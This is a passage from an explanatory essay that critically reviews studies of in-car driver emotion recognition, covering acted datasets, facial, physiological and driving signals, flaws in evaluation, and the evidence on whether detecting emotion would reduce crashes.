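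Yang and colleagues instead decided on each emotion in advance and asked people to perform it for InCarEmo, the 2026 dataset made partly by staff of the carmaker SERES. The team chose topics such as traffic and trip planning, and the language model GPT-4o wrote roughly 2,000 conversations on them. A language model assigned emotions to the lines, and trained annotators reviewed both the lines and the emotions. The team trained 25 participants to perform the conversations in pairs, as driver and passenger, and filmed them in parked cars with a dashcam below the rear-view mirror.

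Experts checked each of the about 3,600 clips, and participants re-recorded any in which someone mumbled, covered their face or failed to express the intended emotion consistently. Three experts then labelled each clip independently and agreed very closely, with a kappa of .87.

The team's own model classified emotions as neutral, happy, sad, angry, surprised or anxious. The table shows its accuracy with different signals.

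| Signals | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Words | 41.7% |
| Video | 71.0% |
| Voice | 73.8% |
| Voice and words | 80.0% |
| Video and voice | 81.1% |
| Video, voice and words | 82.3% |

These figures show that an ordinary dashcam in a real cabin captures enough detail for software to recognise many emotions when people display them clearly. The face, voice and words all came from the same performances, so they can be compared fairly. The voice was slightly more informative than the face, and the camera added only about two percentage points once the model had the voice and the words.

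When a participant's expression did not fit the script, the researchers removed that take and filmed another, so the figures don't measure how often angry drivers look angry. For the driver in the earlier example, who scowled in a quarter of angry minutes, this would be like deleting the other three quarters. The retakes also make the experts' close agreement less surprising.

Yang and colleagues kept the people in the test out of the training data, which avoids the main problem with the on-road study from Chongqing. But they tested on only a tenth of the data, probably two or three of the 25 participants, so choosing different people might have produced a noticeably different score.

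Without any training on the dataset, GPT-4o answered 57.6% of the test correctly from the images alone and 75.6% when it also had the words. The words may have given it an advantage because it had written the scripts.

Acting is less of a problem for drowsiness and distraction, which InCarEmo also covers. A participant who pretends to doze off still closes their eyes, and one who pretends to be distracted by a phone still holds it, whereas one who pretends to be furious may not feel angry. The team's model was right about 85% of the time on fatigue clips and 81% on distraction clips.

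### Darkness, glasses and a mouthful of sandwich

Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of darkness using 140 images taken by day and 140 taken at night. Their network matched 96.6% of the daytime labels and 81.2% of the night-time ones. When they trained it only on daytime images, its night-time score fell to 62.4%. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the scores are more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting performance in a new car. They suggest that suppliers need to train their software on the lighting conditions in which it will be used.

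The Chongqing researchers used ordinary colour cameras, but many production systems use infrared because it works in a dark cabin. Expressions are not necessarily harder to recognise in infrared. On the acted clips in InCarEmo, a general-purpose image network called CLIP was right 47% of the time with infrared images and 24% with colour ones. Infrared helps less with glare than with darkness, because sunlight also contains infrared. A low sun also makes drivers squint, which changes the face whatever camera is used.

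Glasses are a smaller obstacle than they might seem, because 18 of the 25 drivers in Chongqing wore them. In the Siemens simulator, however, glasses were one reason the software failed on some riders, and reflections from the screen interfered with the area around the eyes. Sunglasses can hide that area completely from an ordinary camera. The standard expressions for anger, fear and surprise all include eyelid movements, so the software would have to rely on the rest of the face.

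Ihme and colleagues removed every frame in which the driver's head was turned or tilted sideways by more than ten degrees, or pointed too far up or down. This excluded 10.6% of their data, even though their drivers had a single screen straight in front of them. On a real road, people also check mirrors and look over their shoulders, especially at junctions and in heavy traffic, where other drivers are most likely to annoy them. The camera may therefore lose sight of the face most often when drivers are likely to be annoyed. If it lost the face in 30% of angry moments, software that recognised anger in 60% of the remaining moments would catch only 42% of the total.

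Most of these studies avoided the facial movements caused by talking. Abdić and colleagues analysed faces only while the navigation system was speaking and the driver was listening. Xiao and colleagues told their drivers not to chat and cut any conversation that happened anyway. Yang and colleagues instead filmed people speaking their lines, so their emotion clips don't show how the software would treat a silent driver.

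Talking could be mistaken for frustration because the frustrated pattern in the parcel experiment consisted mostly of lip and chin movements. People press their lips together to say "map" and pucker them to say "route". Chewing and drinking through a straw use many of the same muscles, so they would presumably cause false alarms too. InCarEmo includes clips of people drinking and smoking as examples of distraction, but the team did not test which emotions its software would assign to them.

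A car could avoid some of these errors by giving no reading while the driver is talking or eating, or while part of the face is hidden. But it would then give hardly any readings for a driver who talks or sings for the whole trip.

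## Do other sensors or knowledge of the situation solve the problem?

Besides the driver's face, a car can use the data it already records on steering, braking, speed and location, and it usually has a microphone. A watch or a sensor in the steering wheel could also measure pulse and sweat. Many developers accept that faces can mislead and hope that these extra signals will make up for it. *DRER* (Oh, Ryu and colleagues, 2021), a paper by researchers at Kookmin University in Seoul and Hyundai, gives the example of a driver who frowns at the sunlight without being in a bad mood.

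Adding other signals can help in principle because, as the earlier example showed, a weak sign becomes much more informative when an independent one supports it. A second signal helps most when its false alarms have different causes from those of the first. Low sun, for example, makes people scowl but shouldn't make their hearts race. However, the other signals also have plenty of false alarms.

| Signal | What the sensor measures | What else changes it |
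|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | How easily a small current crosses the skin, which rises with sweat | Heat, effort, a deep breath, loose electrodes |
| Heart rate | Beats per minute | Exertion, caffeine, fever |
| Heart-rate variability | How much the time between beats varies, partly in step with breathing | Talking, sighing, age, fitness |
| Voice | Loudness, pitch and tone | Road noise, loud music, a cold |
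| Steering and pedals | Wheel angle, pedal position, brake pressure | Bends, traffic, being late |
| Driving situation | Speed, traffic, road type, weather | Much of it is the same for every driver on the road |

### The body shows arousal better than emotion

The autonomic nervous system controls the heart and sweat glands without conscious effort and prepares the body for action. When a driver gets angry, it may speed up the heart and make the palms sweat. It can do much the same when the driver is thrilled by a song, frightened by a lorry or trying to work out which lane to take. A jump in skin conductance is therefore fair evidence that the driver's body has become more activated, but poor evidence of the cause.

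In a 2016 driving simulation experiment cited by Oh and colleagues, Ooi and colleagues used skin conductance to tell stressed driving from neutral driving, and angry driving from neutral driving, with about 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 70% when they tried to tell stress from anger, where guessing would give about 50%.

Even a perfect arousal detector would be poor at detecting anger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver is angry in 2% of minutes, excited in 3% and busy with difficult traffic in 10%, with no overlap, and that arousal is high in all of these minutes and no others. The driver would then be angry in only 2 of every 15 high-arousal minutes. Facial movements could help separate excitement from the other two states if the driver smiled, but they would help less in telling anger from workload, because people also scowl when they concentrate.

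### Is there a bodily pattern for each emotion?

A combination of measurements might distinguish emotions even though no single measurement does. For example, anger might raise both blood pressure and skin temperature, while fear raises one and lowers the other. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, tested this in a meta-analysis of 202 laboratory studies of adults. In each study, researchers tried to produce an emotion, for example by showing a film or harassing the participants, and measured how the body changed from its resting state.

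The researchers extracted 739 of these changes, covering anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and a neutral condition. They analysed each category separately, then checked whether a pattern-recognition program could use several measures at once to tell the categories apart. They also tested whether differences in method, such as using films or imagined scenes, explained why results varied.

About 59% of the bodily measures rose on average across the emotion categories, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Results also differed between studies of the same emotion. For 54% of the average changes, at least 30% of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance, and differences in method explained little of it.

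Constructed emotion theory predicts this result, and Barrett was one of the meta-analysis's two senior authors. According to the theory, the body prepares for what the person is about to do. Someone who shouts in anger needs a different supply of blood and oxygen from someone who freezes in anger, so their hearts should behave differently. A basic emotion theorist can reply, as Robert Levenson has, that laboratory emotions may be too weak to bring out the true pattern. The meta-analysis can't rule this out, because it excluded measurements from everyday life. But this reply wouldn't help a carmaker much, since most irritation while driving is probably mild too.

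Sylvia Kreibig, however, reviewed 134 studies in 2010 and saw strong evidence of distinct bodily patterns for different emotions. Siegel and colleagues object that she reported the most typical response for each emotion without giving larger studies more weight.

Some individual experiments have also told emotions apart by bodily signals. This matters more for cars than the theoretical dispute does, because a carmaker doesn't need a universal pattern for anger if a program can still recognise it. But the patterns don't seem to carry over from one experiment to another. Two teams, which published in 2010 and 2013, used the same music and film clips to produce emotions. Each found patterns that separated the emotions in its own data, but the two sets of patterns did not match. If patterns differ even between laboratories that play the same clips, a supplier can hardly assume that a laboratory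 pattern will hold on a motorway.

The meta-analysis included only research published by the end of 2013, and some later results look better. Oh and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Al Machot and colleagues in which a neural network sorted emotional states into four categories with 81% accuracy, using skin conductance alone and without being tailored to the individual. The categories combined high or low valence (how pleasant a state is) with high or low arousal. Because the network had to separate pleasant from unpleasant states, the result is evidence that skin conductance can indicate more than arousal. But anger and fear fall into the same category, so the network could have scored 100% without telling them apart.

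### Heartbeats, voices and steering wheels

In a test on real roads, heart-rate variability predicted drivers' emotions about as well as guessing. *The Empathetic Car* (Liu, Koch and colleagues, 2021) took a method that had recognised both valence and arousal with more than 80% accuracy in a laboratory, where people sat and listened to emotional sounds, and applied it to about 65 hours of ordinary driving around Stuttgart. The task was to classify each of eight readings, including anger, joy and valence, as high or low for that driver. The study tried several kinds of classifier to find the one that best suited the data, but the average F1 score for drivers left out of the training data was 49%. High and low were about equally common, so guessing would have scored about 50%.

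However, the test may understate how well heartbeats indicate emotion. The researchers took their labels from Affectiva's software, which had scored the drivers' faces. A low score therefore shows that heartbeats didn't match the software's reading of the face, and the heartbeats may have been closer to what the drivers felt.

Drivers also have to wear the sensors. Liu's participants wore chest electrodes for only the first two weeks of a four-month study, because wearing them longer might have been uncomfortable. The Kookmin and Hyundai team chose skin conductance partly because a sensor can measure it at the palm or wrist.

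A microphone needs no contact with the driver, and in Yang's acted clips the voice was a slightly better guide to emotion than the face. But people raise their voices over road noise and speak slowly and firmly to an assistant that has misheard them, whether or not they are annoyed. El-Tawil's audio models also failed to predict how aroused speakers felt. When a driver is alone and silent, there is no speech to analyze.

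Steering and pedals, by contrast, have the advantage that every driver uses them all the time. For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues recorded 675 hours of driving by nine people. They took the wheel angle, pedal positions, speed and acceleration from the car's internal network, and used a forward-facing camera to count and measure nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. A neural network combined these data to predict the eight readings over ten-minute stretches.

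The network's average F1 score was 71% when it had trained on other journeys by the same driver, and 59% for a new driver. Anger was one of the easier emotions to predict for new drivers, at 63%, while predictions of fear and surprise were no better than guesses. Data from the steering wheel alone worked almost as well as all the car's internal signals together, which suggests that how people steer is related to what their faces do.

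This is an impressive amount of real driving, but the labels again limit what it can show about emotion. The face software scored anger from 0 to 100 in each frame, and the researchers averaged the scores over ten-minute stretches. They labeled a stretch "high anger" if its average was at or above that driver's own median. By this definition, about half of each person's driving is high in anger, even if they were calm for all four months.

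The model may also have learned the software's mistakes. Its inputs included the time of day and the time since sunset. If a driver squinted into the sun on the same commute each evening and the software scored the squint as anger, the model could correctly predict the software's "high anger" label from the time of day. Adding sensors doesn't correct labels that were based on the face.

### A "real emotion" recogniser

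The Kookmin and Hyundai researchers avoided this problem by not using the face to produce their labels. They wanted to recognise the driver's "real emotion", including emotions the face doesn't fully reveal. They reported 88.6% accuracy across eight categories: neutral, happy, excited, fearful, angry, depressed, bored and relieved.

To induce each emotion, the researchers showed 13 participants a four- to six-minute video that 70 other people had rated beforehand, and asked them to write about a similar experience of their own. The participants reported their emotions in a survey and then drove for five minutes in a simulator built around a Hyundai Sonata, while a camera filmed their faces and electrodes measured their skin conductance.

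The researchers labelled each whole drive with the emotion they had set out to produce, and treated that label as the truth. If a participant watched the angry video, all five minutes counted as angry, even if the participant calmed down early in the drive. The researchers had self-reports from just before each drive but did not use them as labels.

One network, trained on the internet pictures in AffectNet, scored each image of the face for valence and arousal. A second network took these scores and the skin conductance, averaged over a tenth of a second, and output one of the eight emotions.

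| Signals | Accuracy, smaller network | Accuracy, larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | 33.1% | 35.8% |
| Face | 37.6% | 41.1% |
| Both | 65.8% | 88.0% |

Guessing would give 12.5%, so each signal carried some information about which drive it came from. The jump to 88% when the signals were combined could mean that two incomplete signals complemented each other, but there is also an explanation that gives less credit to combining sensors.

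Each participant drove once for each emotion, making 104 drives in total. The researchers cut these into 310,389 samples of a tenth of a second and used 64% for training, 16% to check progress and 20% for the final test. They don't mention keeping any driver or drive out of the training data. If they assigned the samples at random, about 87% of the test samples came immediately before or after a training sample, and skin conductance barely changes in a tenth of a second.

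The network could therefore have learned to recognise drives instead of emotions. Skin conductance differs from day to day with the weather, the electrodes and the person's health, and each participant's eight drives took place over several days. One number narrows down which drive a sample came from, and three together narrow it down much further. Since each drive had only one label, identifying the drive was enough to get the emotion right. The improvement with a larger network fits this explanation because larger networks can memorise more, though they can also learn more complicated genuine patterns.

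It would be fairer to train the system on twelve people and test it on the thirteenth. Until somebody does that, the 88.6% is very weak evidence of how well the system would work for a new owner.

### Predicting emotion from the road

A more radical approach is to infer the driver's emotions only from data about the drive. *VEmotion* (Bethge, 2021) describes a phone app that does this using speed, acceleration, traffic, road type and weather, and reports that it outperformed facial expression recognition by 29%. Bethge did the work at Porsche. The doctoral thesis *Machine Learning Systems for Human Emotional States* (Bethge, 2023) reprints the study and gives details of that result.

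Twelve people each fixed a phone to the windscreen of their own car and drove wherever they were going, for 16 minutes on average. Every 60 seconds the phone beeped and they said aloud what they were feeling. The researchers used these answers as the labels. They also sent camera images of the driver to Microsoft's face software for comparison. The table shows how often each method matched the driver's answer.

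| Driver's answer | Labelled moments | Face software correct | Situation model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5,780 | 84% | 81% |
| Happy | 2,839 | 6% | 60% |
| Surprised | 177 | 0% | 28% |
| Angry | 130 | 0% | 9% |
| Disgusted | 60 | 0% | 0% |

Overall, the situation model was right 72% of the time and the face software 56%, a relative difference of 29%. The face software classed most of the happy moments as neutral and never recognised anger. Adding its output to the situation model made almost no difference, so the face provided little information beyond what the situation already provided.

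The situation model had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers trained it on these drivers' answers but used the face software without retraining it. They also tested the situation model on other stretches of the same journeys it was trained on. Each person made only one trip, so the driver's age, the weather and the mood reported before setting off could identify the driver. A model that had learned that a particular driver usually reports being happy would do well on the next stretch without using any information about traffic.

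The model's accuracy fell to 64% on people it had not trained on, compared with 59% for the face. Neutral answers made up 64% of the data, so a program that always predicted "neutral" would have done about as well. Bethge, Coelho and colleagues (2022) found a similar 7% advantage over the face for new drivers in a follow-up that also used audio.

Neither method has been shown to find angry drivers. The labelled moments are about 1.1 seconds apart and each spoken answer covers about a minute, so the 130 angry moments probably come from only two or three answers.

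A forecast based on the road also describes what people tend to feel there, which may not be what this driver feels. That is enough for some purposes, such as recommending a pleasant road, which doesn't require detecting anyone's mood. The thesis describes a navigation app that predicts emotions for different roads and suggests a "happy" route. People who didn't know which route they were on felt better after driving the happy one.

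### Does context make the inference safe?

Rana el Kaliouby, who co-founded Affectiva and became deputy chief executive of Smart Eye after the takeover, has defended emotion recognition by appealing to context. In an interview with Desmond for *Empathic AI Making Headway; Skeptics Abound*, she called it naive to assume that a smile means happiness or a frown sadness, and said that software should consider how an expression develops and what the driver's hands are doing. As an example of context, she said that if a driver's eyes are closed, "it is safe to infer they are falling asleep at the wheel."

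She is right about the example. People close their eyes to pray, kiss or enjoy music, and being in a car rules out most of these. But sleep is not an emotion, so the example supports only drowsiness detection, which hardly anyone disputes. It doesn't show whether context makes it safe to infer anger.

Context could help with anger by explaining away some scowls, such as those caused by a low sun. That would reduce false alarms, and the earlier calculations showed how much a car gains from having fewer of them. This is probably the best case for el Kaliouby's argument, because a car's system can use the position of the sun, which isn't available for a photograph from the internet.

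Context could also show that anger is more likely than usual, which made a scowl much more informative in the earlier gridlock example. Suppose another car has just cut in, and 20% of drivers in that position are angry. A near miss also makes calm drivers concentrate, which can make them scowl too. If 25% of the angry drivers scowl and 15% of the others do, a scowl means anger only 29% of the time. Knowing about the near miss raises the probability of anger from 2% to 20%, and seeing the scowl adds only nine points. A carmaker might not need to read the face at all, since the car could leave a bigger gap and hold back phone calls after every near miss.

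The car also can't detect many of the things that make people angry. A driver on an empty road in lovely weather may be thinking about a row at breakfast. Requardt's *An Experimental Paradigm* deliberately uses memories to evoke emotion. Drivers recall emotional events in conversation and do extra tasks, which together are meant to produce frustration, mild anxiety and positive feelings on real roads. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center developed the method because they thought the field lacked realistic driving data containing these emotions.

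El Kaliouby told Desmond that a generic system "gets you 70 percent of the way there" and that the rest takes customisation for each use. Any serious system should probably use context, but someone still has to collect drivers' own reports in those contexts, or the developer is only guessing what the context means.

### Learning one driver's habits

Subtracting each driver's usual level, as in the example of Ana's and Ben's brows, can also correct other signals, such as the skin conductance of someone whose hands are always damp. The Kookmin team and Liu's team both did something similar. Bethge cites an experiment by Kosch and colleagues in which recalibrating face software for each user improved its emotion readings by 33%.

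A car might do better still if it learned how a particular person drives. In Liu's study, the F1 score was 71% with personal training and 59% without. Performance levelled off after the network had been trained on about 40% of the training data, or roughly 18 hours of driving per person, so years of data might not improve it much.

A less obvious drawback of subtracting a driver's average is that the average includes readings from when the driver was angry, so the car can miss anger in people who are often angry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two drivers both have a skin conductance of 4 when calm and 6 when angry, and the car reacts to readings at least 1.5 above a driver's average. The first driver is angry 2% of the time, so their average is 4.04, and the car reacts because an angry reading is 1.96 above it. The second is angry half the time, so their average is 5, and the car never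 reacts because an angry reading is only 1 above it.

A baseline from calm periods would solve this, but the car would first need to identify when the driver was calm. It could prompt the driver to say so, although some people don't know or won't say. The prompts would also have to continue, because baselines drift. A driver may start taking beta blockers, which slow the heart, or move house and start driving on a ring road instead of a quiet country road. Two people who share a car need separate profiles, and the car has to identify which of them is driving.

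Personal data also can't separate causes that always occur together. If a driver is both annoyed and squinting into the sun on the same road every evening, even a thousand evenings of recordings won't show whether annoyance or sunlight lowered the brows. The system needs recordings from evenings when only one of the two is present, such as a cloudy evening when the driver is annoyed or a sunny one when the driver is in a good mood.

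A baseline can show fairly directly that a driver is behaving differently from usual, for example braking harder and speaking less. That might be enough for the car to suggest a break without identifying an emotion. Anger could explain both changes, but new boots could also cause the harder braking, and a sore throat could cause the driver to speak less.

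## Would reading emotion make driving safer?

Suppliers present emotion recognition to carmakers mainly as a safety technology. In *Legitimating Emotion Tracking Technologies in Driver Monitoring Systems*, Doerfler and Stark (2024) studied how three suppliers (Cerence, Affectiva and Smart Eye) justify it. They read 11 patents, 10 technical papers and a range of advertising and investor documents, and found that the main justifications were safety, which was the most common, and personalisation.

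Most of the statistics in this material aren't about emotion. Smart Eye said that somebody dies in traffic every 24 seconds, and Affectiva that distracted driving kills nine people a day, but neither number measures how many people die because a driver was angry or sad. All three companies also promised to combat drowsiness and distraction, which, as Doerfler and Stark point out, have little to do with emotion. Doerfler and Stark set out to be critical and examined only what the companies claim, so their paper can't establish whether the claims are true.

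Reading emotion would make driving safer only if emotion raises the risk of a crash, the car can detect that emotion, and the car's response lowers the risk. Even a perfect detector would not prevent crashes if the car had no useful way to respond.

### Ten times the risk, judged from video

The most striking evidence that emotion makes driving more dangerous comes from a study by Thomas Dingus and colleagues. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016) reports that drivers were nearly ten times as likely to crash when they were "observably angry, sad, crying, or emotionally agitated". The researchers compared 905 crashes that caused injury or property damage with almost 20,000 clips of ordinary driving. The data came from cameras, radar and other sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers, who drove over 35 million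 miles.

The tenfold figure is an odds ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that viewers see a strong emotion in 18 of 900 crash clips and 40 of 20,000 ordinary clips. The odds are 18 to 882 in the crash clips and 40 to 19,960 in the ordinary ones, and their ratio is about 10. Because crashes are rare, this is close to the ratio of crash risk with a strong emotion to crash risk without one.

According to NEJM Journal Watch, the researchers identified impairment, which included emotion, from 20 seconds of video. They did not ask the drivers what they felt, so the labels are observers' judgements. This partly supports using a camera, because if drivers who look agitated crash more often, a car could treat that look as a warning sign without establishing what the driver feels. But the researchers' viewers could use crying, gestures and the traffic as well as the face. And a driver who was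 furious but kept a blank face was presumably counted as unemotional, so the study can't show how dangerous that driver was.

The ratio may also be too high. The people coding the crash clips presumably knew that a crash was coming, so they could have mistaken an ambiguous grimace for anger. In the invented example, if they had wrongly marked nine of the 18 crash clips as emotional, the true ratio would be about 5. The drivers may also have been reacting to the danger itself. In a related analysis of the same crashes, which Dingus describes in *Naturalistic Driving Studies Fatigue Results*, reviewers watched from 20 seconds before the event that set off each crash until 10 seconds after it.

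The tenfold figure also depends on what emotional driving is compared with. Dingus and colleagues compared it with "model driving", in which the driver was alert, attentive and sober. Dingus says this comparison produces higher odds ratios. For one measure of drowsiness, Dingus reports a ratio of 2.80, but the percentages on the same slide (about 10% of crashes and 6% of ordinary driving) give only about 1.7. The stricter comparison presumably explains much of the difference. Most people are not model drivers even when calm, so calming them down would remove less risk than the tenfold figure suggests.

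In *Adjusted Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Driver Behavior Errors*, Young re-analysed the data on dangerous manoeuvres and found further problems. For example, drivers who were speeding had often made other errors in the same clip, while drivers in the comparison group had made none, which inflated the ratios. The researchers also hadn't matched the clips by time of day or distance from a junction. Other drivers are most annoying at junctions, where many crashes also happen, so location could explain some of the link between emotion and crashes. Young did not recalculate the ratio for emotion, so this analysis doesn't show how far it would fall.

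Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From emotion to safety-critical events*, looked at the order of events in 193 episodes of emotional driving. In 80% of the crashes and 67% of the near-crashes, the driver showed emotion and then made an error before the crash or near-crash. We would expect that order if emotion causes crashes. But when something on the road had provoked the anger, drivers were more likely to make the error before they showed any emotion. In those cases, a camera would detect the anger too late to prevent the error. Every episode involved emotion, so the study can't show how often calm drivers make the same errors.

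Later writers sometimes apply the tenfold figure to a narrower range of emotions than the original study measured. *ViE-Take*, a paper on a dataset about emotion in automated driving, cites it as the effect of anger on crash risk, although the original category also included sadness, crying and agitation. Hankey (2016), in *Distractions and emotions*, described the team's results more carefully, attributing the extra risk to "certain observable emotional states".

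A state that makes a crash ten times as likely still causes few crashes if drivers are rarely in it. Emotion, drowsiness, drink and drugs together appeared in only 1.92% of the ordinary clips, so visible emotion alone must have been rarer. In the invented example, visible emotion appeared in 2% of crashes. If it caused the tenfold risk, nine in ten of those crashes would not have happened without it, so a system that instantly calmed every visibly emotional driver would prevent about 1.8% of all crashes.

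### What anger and sadness do to driving

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because researchers decide who gets angry. In *Introducing a multivariate model for predicting driving performance*, Roidl, Siebert and colleagues (2013) provoked people with film clips in one simulator study and annoying traffic in another. In both, very angry people drove faster and accelerated harder. In *Simulating the effect of different lighting conditions on left-turn driving behavior*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2022) showed some of their 32 participants a traffic video designed to anger them. Those participants then turned left through smaller gaps in traffic than the others did.

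*Driver Emotion Recognition Algorithm for Driving Behavior Analysis* (Zhao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from real roads. Happy drivers mostly held the accelerator steady, whereas angry ones repeatedly stamped on it. The car used up to 14.2% more fuel when the driver was angry.

Anger seems to affect the risks people choose to take more than it affects their skill. *Driving anger dimensions and their relationship with aberrant driver behavior in Lebanon* cites a meta-analysis in which the correlation between driving anger and errors was .179, so differences in anger accounted for about 3% of the variation in errors (.179 squared). The paper also cites other studies that found a weak link or none.

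Unpleasant feelings don't always make people drive worse. In *Influences of Emotion on Driving Decisions at Different Risk Levels*, people in a negative mood brought on by traffic-related material chose to slow down more often than people in a neutral mood, especially when the risk was high. The researchers concluded that showing drivers footage of crashes would be good safety training. So a low valence score alone wouldn't show whether a driver was likely to speed up or slow down.

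The evidence on sadness is weaker. *The Effects of the Driver's Mental State and Passenger Compartment Conditions* cites research in which people going through a divorce had more accidents and broke more traffic rules than other drivers. But divorce also disrupts sleep and changes where and when people drive. The same paper describes an experiment that induced joy, sadness and anger. The negative emotions led to dangerous driving, though in some cases emotion had no effect when the driving was demanding.

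Susindar and Ferris (2023) note in *Evaluating Emotion Regulation Techniques for Supporting Driving Safety and Performance* that very happy people also speed and drive aggressively. A car that tried to make its driver as cheerful as possible could therefore increase the risk.

A better reason for carmakers to want a detector is that drivers may not notice their own anger. For *Am I Really Angry?* (2023), researchers put 30 people in a simulator after making them slightly, moderately or very angry. The slightly angry drivers did not recognise that they were angry, but they still sped. A warning from the car could be useful to these drivers, since they won't know that they should calm down. But anger too mild for the driver to notice is probably also hard to see on the driver's face.

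There is fairly good evidence that strong, visible emotion, especially anger, raises crash risk. How much it raises the risk is much less certain.

### One hour of alarms

Detection is the weakest of the three premises. In *Automatic Inference of Driving Task Demand from Visual Cues of Emotion*, an early attempt by Soro and Rakotonirainy, the software classified 91% of expressions correctly in a standard laboratory collection but gave "hardly any meaningful result" on images of drivers. On four real drives, it couldn't find a face in between 31% and 46% of the frames. Current software is much better at finding faces, but a good anger detector would still give many false alarms because anger is rare.

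The driver in the earlier example is angry in 2% of minutes. Suppose the car takes one reading a minute, detects anger in 25% of the angry minutes, and wrongly reports it in 1% of the others. Over a week with ten hours of driving, the driver would be angry for 12 minutes on average. The car would detect about three of those minutes and miss nine, and it would give about six false alarms in the other 588 minutes. With the original false-positive rate of 5%, it would give about 29 false alarms.

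Successive readings are not independent, because a driver who squints into the sun this minute will probably squint in the next one too. This doesn't change the averages, but it means false alarms would cluster. If readings were independent, about 45% of hours would contain at least one false alarm. If false alarms always came in runs of five minutes, the driver would have a run about once every eight and a half hours, and would probably find the car's responses absurd during it.

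Watching a driver for longer also helps less if the chances of detecting anger from one minute to the next aren't independent. If the car had an independent 25% chance of detecting anger each minute, it would detect a ten-minute episode at least once in 94% of cases (1 − 0.75¹⁰). But suppose a quarter of drivers always scowl when angry and the rest never do. The average detection rate would still be 25%, but the car would miss three quarters of angry drivers however long it watched them. Real drivers are presumably somewhere in between.

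Requiring two readings in a row before raising an alarm has the same limitation as smoothing. If the readings were independent, two false positives in a row would occur only once in 10,000 pairs of calm minutes, but one long squint can cause both.

### What a wrong reading costs

An alarm that is wrong two times out of three can still be worthwhile, depending on how much the car's response helps when the driver is angry and how much it harms when the driver isn't. With 0.3 true and 0.6 false alarms an hour, the response helps overall only if its benefit to an angry driver is at least about twice its harm to a calm one. With the 5% false-positive rate, the benefit would have to be at least about ten times the harm.

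Missing anger is usually the least harmful mistake. A driver whose anger goes undetected is no worse off than in a car with no detector, unless they have come to rely on the detector. Playing a calm song to a driver who is already calm also does very little harm.

A spoken or written warning carries more risk. Reading a message takes the driver's eyes off the road, and Virginia Tech reports that distractions that do this more than double the risk of a crash. A calm driver who is squinting at a road sign may also become angry if told to calm down. After enough false alarms, people tend to ignore a system or switch it off, and if it also warns about drowsiness, they may lose that useful warning too.

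Misreading a driver's emotion is most serious when the car changes how it drives in response. If the car misread a scowl and left a bigger gap to the vehicle in front, the driver might not notice, but if it suddenly slowed down on a motorway, the driver behind might have to brake hard.

Some developers want to use emotion to manage the transfer of control in partly automated cars, which drive themselves on some roads but ask a person to take over in situations they can't handle. Mood may affect how well people do this. *ViE-Take* cites a simulator study by Du and colleagues in which people in a pleasant mood took over more smoothly, with less abrupt acceleration. But a car that didn't hand over control to an angry-looking driver would have to keep driving in a situation it couldn't handle. A low sun could cause both problems at once by dazzling the car's forward camera and making the driver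 squint, which could look like anger. The car may sometimes be able to stop safely instead, but then it should probably stop because nobody has taken the wheel, regardless of the driver's expression.

### Calming an angry driver

Many companies propose ways for cars to respond to drivers' emotions, but far fewer researchers have tested whether those responses improve driving. Susindar and Ferris ran one of the more direct tests. They made people angry or happy, gave them simulated drives that tempted them to take risks, and compared visual, sound and scent interventions with no intervention. They concluded that interventions "can have a positive effect" on speeding, tailgating, behaviour at yellow lights and how demanding the drive felt.

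This is evidence that a car could help an angry driver, but the experiment did not test the harder task of detecting anger with a camera. The researchers knew who was angry because they had caused the anger, partly with red lighting and a high-pitched ringing that stopped and started at random. They did not test how the same interventions affect drivers whom a camera has wrongly labelled angry. Someone annoyed by a noise in a laboratory may also be easier to calm than someone who has just had a row with their boss.

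Susindar and Ferris also describe earlier studies of voice prompts. In 2011, Harris and Nass used them to help drivers who were upset see an event in a less upsetting way. Jeon and colleagues found that simple instructions such as "take a deep breath" reduced anxiety in anxious drivers. But drivers have to listen to the voice and think about what it says, which may use attention needed for the road. Susindar and Ferris were therefore interested in interventions that require little or no thought.

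Scent is one such intervention. In a 2020 study, Dmitrenko and colleagues found that the smell of roses led people to drive more slowly and drift out of lane less often. If that result holds up, it weakens the case for detecting emotion, because a carmaker could release a pleasant smell on every journey without monitoring anyone's face. The same is true of any intervention that helps angry drivers and doesn't harm calm ones.

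Carmakers more often suggest music and lighting. Susindar and Ferris explain that a fast tempo and simple harmonies can convey happiness, and they used red light to help make people angry, which suggests that they expect lighting to affect mood too. But this doesn't show that cheerful music or blue light makes an angry person drive more safely. Similarly, drivers whom the navigation app sent along "happy" routes reported feeling better, but that doesn't show they drove better. Doerfler and Stark point out that changing the route may also just move the traffic, and the stress, to other drivers.

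Suppose that visible emotion accounts for 1.8% of crashes, as in the invented example. If a car detected half of the emotional episodes behind those crashes, and its response removed a fifth of the extra risk, it would prevent 0.18% of crashes, or about one in 550. Susindar and Ferris put annual road deaths in the United States at around 37,000. If the same share applied to fatal crashes, an emotion system in every American car would save about 67 lives a year, before subtracting any deaths that false alarms caused. Saving those lives would be well worthwhile, but they are far fewer than one death every 24 seconds.

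A car could also respond to the dangerous driving itself. In most of the crashes that Jiang and colleagues studied, a driving error came between the emotion and the crash. The car already measures its speed and can often measure the gap to the vehicle in front, so it can warn a tailgater without working out why they are too close. Such a warning would also reach dangerous drivers who feel fine. In the simulator studies by Roidl and colleagues, highly motivated men drove the same way whatever their emotional state, so an emotion detector would have missed some of them.

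This approach has limits too. In Young's re-analysis, driving above the speed limit multiplied the odds of a crash by 5.4, but driving too fast for the conditions while within the limit multiplied them by 71.5. A car can easily compare its speed with the limit, but judging a safe speed on a wet bend is much harder. By the time a driver makes an error, the car may have only a second or two to help. Detecting anger might give an earlier warning, but only if the driver showed it before making the error. Drivers angered by something on the road often didn't show it in time.

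### Eyelids are easier than feelings

Drowsiness detection, which the companies often promote alongside emotion recognition, has a much better safety case. One standard measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS ("percentage of eye closure"), the share of time that a person's eyes are at least 80% closed. The Virginia Tech researchers used a threshold of 12%, or about seven seconds in each minute.

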